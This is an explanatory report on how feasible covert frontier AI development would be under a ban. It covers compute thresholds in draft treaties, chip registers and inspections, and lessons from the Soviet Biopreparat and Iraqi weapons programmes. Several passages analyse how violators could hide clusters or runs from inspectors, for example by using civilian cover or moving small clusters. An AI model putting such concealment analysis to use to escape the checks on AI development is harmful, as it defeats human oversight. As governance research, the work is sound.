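# How feasible is secret frontier AI development under a ban?

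## What would a ban on frontier AI prohibit, and what would count as breaking it in secret?

A ban on frontier AI would be a national or international rule forbidding developers to train AI systems above a chosen level. Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist at a given time, and those close to them. Most people who propose a ban want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all intellectual work, because they doubt that anyone could control it. No such ban is in force, but several groups have drafted one. Their drafts rely largely on controlling the specialised computer chips currently needed to build a frontier system.

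Whether a ban on frontier AI could hold depends partly on how hard it would be to break in secret. A government might sign the agreement and continue development in a guarded building, or a company might continue without telling its government. The difficulty of hiding this work depends on what the ban forbids, and the limits in the drafts differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Training runs and compute

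Current AI models are neural networks. In practice, a neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. Engineers start with random numbers and feed the network an enormous amount of text or other data. A computer compares each of the network's predictions with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. This whole process is called a training run, and it can last for months. Further rounds of adjustment, called post-training, turn the raw model into a useful assistant or a better reasoner.

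The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data,

where a unit is a word or a piece of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion units of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a million billion billion operations. A laptop would need tens of thousands of years.

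AI chips are processors that perform many such operations at once. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 989 trillion a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work, and analysts express the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents". Developers link thousands of these chips in data centers, which are buildings equipped to power and cool them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, day and night. "Compute" is the usual word for both the amount of calculation and the hardware that performs it.

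Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. A ban on certain programs or mathematical methods would be harder to enforce, since code and data are easy to copy and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Compute also depends on very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

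Compute also serves as a proxy for a model's abilities, which no one can confidently predict before training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting FLOP for this reason, though they would have preferred to limit abilities directly.

Compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as methods improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that pace, in a little over four years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10^26 today. Their draft therefore limits compute and also forbids research that advances frontier AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and they hope this makes the ban on it verifiable, though checking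 it looks much harder than counting chips.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft is a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition, form its first Executive Council, and try to bring in nearly every other state. A technical body under the council would coordinate the inspections.

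The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open the code and data to review, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission. Models that predate the agreement have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP of further training, because the weights of many are already public and nobody can withdraw them. The technical body may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

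Any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, must also be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Each state has 120 days to find its clusters and register them, with location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold of 16 is based on how long that many H100s would take to reach the training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small cluster that is legally unregistered could therefore enter the monitored band, by accident or on purpose, but would need years to reach the prohibited one.

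A secret violation can therefore happen in a registered building or in an unregistered one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, between unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centers. At a registered site, inspectors know where the chips are and have to work out what they are being used for. An unregistered cluster breaks the MIRI draft once the 120 days are up, even if it never trains anything. Inspectors who found one would not need to prove motive, because the draft treats all unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt at superintelligence.

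A covert project is AI development that breaks the ban and that its developers hide from those who verify compliance. A state that renounces the agreement and trains AI openly is a different problem, because it is easy to detect and the remedy is sanctions or force.

### What the choice of threshold changes

Of three other proposals from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10^27. The table lists these thresholds, which Koopmanschap and Barten collected, with a rough estimate of the hardware needed to reach each one. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 10^22 FLOP in four months, so dividing a threshold by 10^22 gives the number of chips needed for a four-month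 run.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | H100s to reach the prohibited level in four months | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW |

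A developer trying to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP quickly and in secret would have to hide an industrial site that uses as much power as a small city. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the equipment to hide would fit in a 12-metre container, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is far smaller than the size below which they think hidden facilities are hard to find. Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of computing, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. A training run would take about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the lower speed and about four months at the higher one.

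Inspectors could enforce the high threshold, but it permits far more training, and nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow runs hundreds of times larger than those behind good models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A secret project could break the ban without threatening anyone. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would violate the MIRI draft, but with 2025 methods it would produce a model no better than those already freely available. To worry other governments, a project would have to use far more compute than the threshold allows or have much better methods than the rest of the world. A low threshold works partly as a margin of safety, because inspectors can miss small violations for a while and still catch a dangerous one. Better algorithms would shrink that margin, so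 its size depends on whether the ban on research holds.

### The position in December 2026

None of these drafts is law, and as of early December 2026 no state or group of states has a binding ban or cap on frontier training in force. The main substitute is a voluntary American accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also used the occasion to back the rapid building of data centers. The reported terms contain no limit on the size of a training run and no register of chips.

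On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines under their accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

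A bill in the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also commit the United States to seek international agreements to the same end. The bill's summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no threshold in FLOP, so inspectors would have little to measure until the agency set one. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

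Governments elsewhere are still at the stage of declarations. Finland has led one calling for AI to remain under human control. Britain had not signed it when *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported on it in September. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since said he wants a G20 deal in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

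### Watching chips, tracking chips, finding chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a ban into three tasks: watching the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new chips from the factory to a registered site, and finding undeclared chips.

Monitoring known chips would involve on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to check that the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to suffice, because someone can switch off the building if all else fails. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that states could not verify rules about data-center computations today but probably could after a few years of serious work, including building special verification hardware. These judgements are compatible, because an inspector can confirm that a chip has no power long before anyone can confirm, without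 reading the owner's secrets, that it is doing only permitted work. But states will be slower to sign an agreement whose fallback is to turn everything off.

Tracking new chips depends on the supply chain staying narrow. Inspectors would follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would also work at present, since no one can build a secret factory for frontier chips.

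People searching for undeclared chips would not know whether there were any to find. If the tracking of new chips worked perfectly, they would need to search only once, for chips that already existed when the agreement began. But that stock is large, and smaller data centers show fewer outward signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, this search would be the first part of enforcement to fail, and that its failure would undo the rest, because inspectors would be monitoring only the compute that owners chose to show them.

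The analysis covers technical feasibility but not law or politics. It does not address how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is almost the only question that matters for one kind of violator.

### Who might cheat

The hardest case is a great power inside the agreement. It would legally hold huge numbers of chips and control the police, utility records and airspace on which a search of its territory depends. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine its own registration drive. Under their draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site requested by another party. The council also needs consensus for proactive decisions, so as that article is written, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft compensates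 by leaving both countries free to do their own intelligence work, from satellites to informants, and detection would probably depend mostly on that work.

A state outside the agreement has made no promises and admits no inspectors, but it lacks hardware. Members would refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines to make them, and would move to sanctions and stronger measures if it pursued frontier AI anyway. Scher and colleagues believe that a determined US–Chinese coalition could absorb or suppress nearly all such efforts. They also estimate that if the United States and China halted without global enforcement, the next-closest developer would overtake them in perhaps a couple of years, so a holdout with a large stock of chips would matter.

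A company or private group acting without its government's knowledge is weaker than either, since its own state is looking for it. The authorities can demand sales records, question the technicians who build data centers, and search premises. This kind of violator becomes a concern if the threshold is low, because a small firm could afford a hundred H100s, which cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices. Very few organisations could spend the $3 billion or so needed for a hundred thousand without anyone asking why.

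### Late discovery, timely discovery and false alarms

Detection lag is the time between the start of a covert programme and its discovery by outsiders. Its significance depends on how long the programme needs to succeed. A ten-year lag leaves time to respond if the programme needs twenty years, but is far too long if it needs two. A ban therefore requires timely detection, which means discovery early enough for others to act before the violation achieves its aim. Wasil and colleagues similarly ask for warning signs that appear before a country has gained any meaningful advantage and are reliable enough that cheating is very likely to come to light.

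For AI, the warning time may be short. The MIRI draft lets existing chips keep running permitted work, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a country that already has chips could attempt superintelligence quickly. They think the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had dismantled its chips and chip factories. They accept the shorter warning to keep the benefits of present-day AI.

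A false alarm is the opposite failure, concluding that a covert programme exists when it does not. Inspectors can never fully rule out a covert programme, because no search can prove that nothing is hidden, and the more weight they give to faint signs, the more false alarms they will raise. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They imagine leaders weighing the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader who wrongly believed that a rival had a secret project could start the race that the ban was meant to stop.

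### The weapons treaties

Nobody has yet enforced a ban on compute, so the evidence about cheating has to come from bans on weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties, recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses material accounting, which detects missing material by comparing what a state has made or imported with what inspectors can find. The MIRI register would do much the same for chips. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition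 of Chemical Weapons, has dealt with 97 declared production facilities. Scher and colleagues took their challenge inspections from this treaty, but they caution that such precedents show only that states can agree to a measure, not whether it will work. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons just as completely but has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto.

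## How did the Soviet Union keep Biopreparat secret, and what exposed it?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme. They ran the programme for about twenty years, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments strongly suspected a violation by 1980, but they learned the programme's real size only after one of its institute directors defected in 1989. The case is relevant to a frontier AI ban because the violator was a great power that had signed the treaty and had plenty of legitimate civilian work with which to conceal the violation.

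### The treaty and the decision to break it

Soviet work on biological weapons dated from the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) is the fullest account, and Leitenberg summarised its findings for the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention after the United States announced in 1969 that it was giving up its own programme. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, as the treaty neared signature, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion of the Soviet programme. The programme became illegal when the convention entered into force in March 1975.

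The Soviet Union's motives for the program are still partly unclear. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the program in large part to Soviet biologists, whose science had fallen far behind the West's. They offered the generals new weapons in return for money and permission to do modern genetics. The generals also feared that the Americans were secretly developing such weapons.

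The Soviet fear of a hidden American biological weapons programme was unfounded, but the Americans had encouraged it. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign against Soviet intelligence, and after 1969 a double agent told the Soviets that the United States still had a secret programme. Officials in Washington stopped the campaign in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the campaign had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty, though it may have strengthened what they already believed. Soviet intelligence never found a site that could have housed the American programme. Even so, the Soviets remained completely convinced that it existed, because they would have cheated in the Americans' place, according to Wellerstein's notes from a talk by Leitenberg (*Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012).

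### Tens of thousands of people

The programme had four main parts, under the Ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health and under Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The budget is hard to establish because Russia still keeps the programme's records classified.

The workforce figures come from one insider, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992 and later wrote the memoir *Biohazard*. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) reports his total as about 70,000 people, of whom some 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, and roughly 15,000 worked at the military institutes. By Alibek's count, more than half the staff belonged to Biopreparat, but Zilinskas wrote in an earlier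 article that the larger and more important part of the programme belonged to the Ministry of Defence.

Accounts also disagree about what the programme achieved. Alibek described a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that Soviet engineers worked on one and never completed or tested it. When Leitenberg was asked about Alibek at the talk that Wellerstein attended, he replied that "some of Alibek is right, some is not". Alibek also had a commercial interest in the threat. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that, by his own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or organisations that hired him. His account still has value, but the 2012 history is safer to rely on where the two conflict.

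### How the secret held

Biopreparat's cover was civilian biotechnology. Zilinskas describes two decrees. A top-secret decree in 1971 gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second decree, in 1974, set up a programme to apply biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. This real civilian programme gave the state an ordinary reason to build laboratories and hire biologists.

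A cover like this is hard to see through from outside. Biological materials give off no radiation, and the line between offensive and defensive research depends largely on intent, as *Bioweapons from Russia* points out. The convention permits defensive work, and even a perfect satellite photograph of a Biopreparat institute would have shown only a research institute, which was legal.

The authorities compartmentalised information within the programme. Zilinskas writes that they classified biological weapons above even nuclear weapons, because the treaty was about to make the biological programme illegal. Access required a special clearance that very few officials held when the expansion began. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made decisions or how the military planned to use the results. According to Wellerstein's notes, only about four people in the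 upper ranks of Mikhail Gorbachev's government knew the full story. So even if Alibek's total of 70,000 is right, far fewer people could have described the whole violation to a foreign government.

The locations of the facilities also helped keep the program secret. Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people with a military microbiology site called Compound 19, was a restricted area for foreigners. Another large facility was in Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan. The United States learned the full extent of that facility only when a team visited in 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent.

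The convention had no inspectors, so outsiders had no right to enter any of these places and depended on national intelligence services. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the American intelligence for the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value", in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). They rate the intelligence for the 1980s only slightly better.

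### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The first strong clue was an accident that caused an anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979, killing at least 66 people. Word of it reached the West through émigrés. That October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report of a germ accident with thousands of deaths, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. An émigré gave American intelligence a much more accurate figure of 40 to 60 deaths. Analysts already had satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, but they did not know to look for evidence of an accident in them until further reports came in months later. They then found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

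In March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. The cover story was plausible because anthrax had been present among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and livestock south of the city had died of it that spring. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes a public health response that matched the story, with posters warning against uninspected meat and checkpoints where officials seized and burned it. Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, came to believe that the KGB and the military had lied to him too. An American professor living in the city on a fellowship noticed nothing extraordinary.

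American agencies rejected the meat story but disagreed about how much they had proved. In 1980 an interagency committee found a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk facility still had an active biological warfare programme, according to the text published as the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident pointed to biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

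Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, doubted even the airborne release. The CIA had asked him to review its evidence, much of which came second-hand from Soviet doctors. Analysts then thought that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within days. Because deaths had continued for almost two months, they supposed that some later victims had eaten contaminated meat. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax this would have caused, so he distrusted the sources. The agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson helped to show was unsubstantiated. That mistake made it harder for the agencies to persuade scientists of their claim about Sverdlovsk, even though it was correct.

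Soviet physicians toured the United States in 1988 with a detailed account of 96 cases, 79 of them supposedly intestinal. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence favoured it.

### Tracing the source

Meselson kept asking to visit the city, and the Russian government allowed it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team worked from a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, and from gravestones, hospital lists and notes that pathologists had made at 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their families, to learn where each patient had been before falling ill.

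They identified 77 patients this way and knew both the home and workplace of 66. They mapped where each of the 66 had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April 1979. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more patients lived in that strip. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far out as 50 km.

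Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so if they were infected there, it happened in the daytime on or after that date. Archived weather records from the local airport show that, between the start of the classes and the first recorded human illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2% of readings. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the pathogen had escaped into the air from the military facility on 2 April. Some people fell ill as much as six weeks later, but inhaled anthrax can take that long to develop, so contaminated meat was not needed to explain the late cases.

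The study is convincing because the evidence came from several independent sources, some of which no Soviet official could have tampered with. But the team wrote that it "remains to be learned" what Compound 19 had been doing and what caused the release. They estimated that the amount released was small enough that it could have come from permitted defensive research, while American weapons experts thought it was far larger. People from the programme later attributed the release to a maintenance mistake at a production facility. Proving a violation therefore required evidence about the work inside the building, which a map of victims could not provide.

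### What the defectors changed

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989, 18 years after the Central Committee had approved the expansion. Western governments had known where to look since the outbreak, but Pasechnik could tell them, as an insider, what the organisation was doing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

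Internal Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the Soviet leadership kept lying in the months that followed. In December 1989 officials decided to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes. In January the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft that proposed telling the West the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all the earlier denials, and the ministry withdrew the wording within a day. Two Central Committee staff members complained that the diplomat responsible had no right to disclose information about biological weapons, even to colleagues.

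Western leaders were slow to press the matter. President George H. W. Bush did not raise it with Gorbachev at their summit in December 1989, when Germany's future was among the more urgent subjects. The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, more than six months after the defection. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as 15 times over the next 14 months to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed.

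After long negotiations, British and American experts first visited the complex in January 1991. The Soviets had had more than a year to prepare since Pasechnik's defection, and Leitenberg writes that they had apparently begun destroying weapons stocks in late 1989. The visits made the experts more suspicious but produced no admission. One inspector later compared Biopreparat to an egg with the weapons programme as its yolk: "They've hard-boiled the egg, and taken out the yolk and hidden it." CounterVortex's *“Bionoia” Part 5* quotes the remark from a 1998 article in The New Yorker.

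Moscow admitted the programme only after the Soviet government fell. Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk epidemic. In April he issued a decree committing Russia to the convention. Alibek defected the same year and revealed much more about Biopreparat. Yet in September 1992 the United States and Britain still said the programme was continuing, and they got Russia to agree to open the military's biological sites. Talks on how to do that collapsed in 1996.

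Western aid programmes for converting Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work gave outsiders regular access to them. But when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russian officials were again denying that an offensive programme had ever existed. In *Book Review*, an assessment of the 2012 history, Carus (2014) notes that almost nothing is known about how the Soviet military planned to use the weapons. Decades after the first defector, the main sources are still people from the civilian side of the programme.

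### How much of this applies to AI

The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on a banned programme and kept its true size hidden for 18 years, so a secret AI project would not necessarily fail because too many people knew about it. A frontier AI project could also use far fewer people. But the chance that someone talks depends on more than headcount. The Soviet state had closed cities and tight control over foreign travel, which not every violator would have.

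A state with a large civilian AI industry could also use it as cover. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve a permitted one, so the state would have an innocent explanation for its data centers, electricity use and specialist staff. Biopreparat's laboratories could similarly pass as legal until someone proved what they were for. The register in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty removes much of this ambiguity, because an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its use. Cover would work much better inside a registered data center, where the chips are legal.

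The negotiators chose in 1971 not to include inspections, but an AI agreement could include them. Wellerstein doubts that verification was technically impossible even then, since a state can disguise research but would struggle to hide tons of stored material. Still, inspectors would need an inventory to check their findings against. The teams of January 1991 had Pasechnik's testimony but no agreed inventory. With a chip register, inspectors could compare the chips they found with the chips declared, and could notice a shortfall before anyone defected. This would work only if the first declaration were roughly honest and the great powers let inspectors in. The Soviet Union had little reason to let them in, because it could veto any action in the UN Security Council.

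The Soviet biological weapons programme left few physical traces, and the most revealing was an accident that killed people outside the facility. Training an AI model carries no comparable risk to people nearby. The other physical traces of an AI project would depend on the compute threshold. A site large enough to break the highest proposed limits quickly would be far harder to disguise than a laboratory. Breaking the lowest limit would take only about a hundred chips, and a site that small would not be much harder to disguise than a laboratory.

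Biopreparat most closely parallels the part of Scher and colleagues' draft that bans research into better AI methods. This research needs little equipment beyond what a permitted software company already has, and whether it breaks the rules depends on the researchers' intent. Britain proposed a research ban for biological weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union struck it out. Like the visitors of 1991, an inspector enforcing a ban on AI research would often have to walk through an ordinary workplace and ask the staff what they were working on.

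## What did intelligence agencies and inspectors find, miss and imagine in Iraq?

Outsiders misjudged Iraq's secret weapons work twice, in opposite directions. In the 1980s they missed a nuclear programme that employed thousands of people. In 2002 American and several foreign intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the country had destroyed its weapons stocks and stopped the nuclear work in 1991. Between the two errors, UN inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme, partly by adding up what Iraq had bought abroad. This took them four years, even though they had legal powers that the Western experts who toured Biopreparat lacked.

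### The programme next door to the inspectors

Iraq signed the NPT in 1968, and IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material it declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre south of Baghdad. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, convinced that Iraq would use it to make material for weapons. Later that year Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). Enrichment concentrates the form of uranium that a bomb needs and is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. The scientist in charge later told inspectors that the programme could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack.

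Albright, who took part in the later inspections, estimates that enrichment alone cost more than $1 billion. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the whole nuclear effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers between 1981 and 1991, and that its equipment and staff may have been worth $5–10 billion. Albright estimates that perhaps a few hundred of these people were essential. Some foreigners also knew parts of the secret, because Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build its first production plant and German specialists helped with another enrichment method.

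Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors were visiting. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* places the research stage of two enrichment methods in buildings there. But the IAEA's job was to confirm that the declared material was where Iraq said it was, and its inspectors generally did not look for undeclared activities.

Intelligence agencies did little better. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the US presidential WMD Commission's 2005 report, says that in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American analysts had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme and therefore expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s. When the US-led coalition started bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). UN inspectors eventually found more than 20 and described 16 of them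 as main facilities. Coalition aircraft never attacked the site at Furat because planners thought it was a general industrial plant, a Pentagon spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

Iraq had not made a useful amount of weapons material by then. Its main enrichment plant was at least a year behind schedule, and Albright writes that it would not have produced its first target quantity before 1992. In August 1990 the Iraqi leadership tried a shortcut and ordered its scientists to make one bomb within six months from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. They fell several months behind, and the coalition's bombing ended the attempt. An inspector would eventually have noticed that the fuel was missing, but perhaps not before Iraq had a weapon. Outsiders learned of this plan only in 1995.

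### What came out after the war

In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare its banned weapons programmes and give them up. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. The Council would lift economic sanctions only once Iraq had disarmed.

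Iraq's first nuclear declaration left out every enrichment plant and every weapons design site. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports, describes how Iraqi crews buried the enrichment equipment, dug it up and drove it from place to place. The second inspection team tracked it to military camps. At one, guards stopped the inspectors at the front gate while a convoy left from the back. The team photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq submitted a much longer declaration that was still incomplete.

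Intelligence had guided the inspectors' search. Defectors had talked to Western governments, and national intelligence agencies passed edited versions of what they knew to the IAEA's team, according to an IAEA account. That September the inspectors found a large store of the programme's documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force, held them for about six hours and removed the reports on weapon design. The inspectors had secured enough other papers to prove that the Al Atheer site was meant to develop and produce nuclear weapons. Iraq had called it a materials plant, but admitted its real purpose on 21 October.

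Iraq kept its enrichment programme hidden for almost ten years, and outsiders discovered its extent only because Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors. Even then, Iraq usually acknowledged an activity only after inspectors had exposed it.

An AI agreement would repeat the IAEA's mistake if its inspectors visited only registered data centers. Iraq's plan to seize the monitored fuel suggests that registered sites could be misused too. A developer could start a forbidden run there between inspections, so continuous monitoring would be much safer than periodic visits, particularly if a dangerous run needed only a few months.

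### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded by relying less on what states declared. In May 1997 its governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's existing inspection agreement. The IAEA's *Statement to the Fifty-second Session of the United Nations General Assembly* describes it as giving the inspection system "added teeth". A state that accepts the protocol reports much more, including nuclear research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit places where the state has declared no material, normally with 24 hours' notice, or less in some cases if they are already on the site. They may also take environmental samples. They can then investigate whether a declaration is complete as well as accurate.

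The protocol binds only states that agree to it, and some have not. It also gives inspectors less freedom than they had in Iraq after 1991, when they could arrive unannounced. For AI, how much a day's notice would help a violator would depend on the compute threshold. Nobody could empty a 100-megawatt data center overnight, but a hundred chips would be as easy to move as the equipment in the Iraqi convoy.

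The protocol also lets IAEA staff decide whether to visit a site, whereas under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of itself. A great power would find it harder to obstruct an AI inspectorate that could begin routine visits to undeclared sites without a vote.

### How growth media exposed the biological programme

UNSCOM had broader powers in Iraq than the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA anywhere. Its inspectors could enter undeclared sites, mostly without warning, and install permanent equipment. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, they monitored more than 300 places that Iraq could have used to make biological weapons, including breweries and pesticide plants, and had 130 cameras at about 30 sites. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, counts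 573 IAEA nuclear inspections up to July 1997, excluding routine monitoring.

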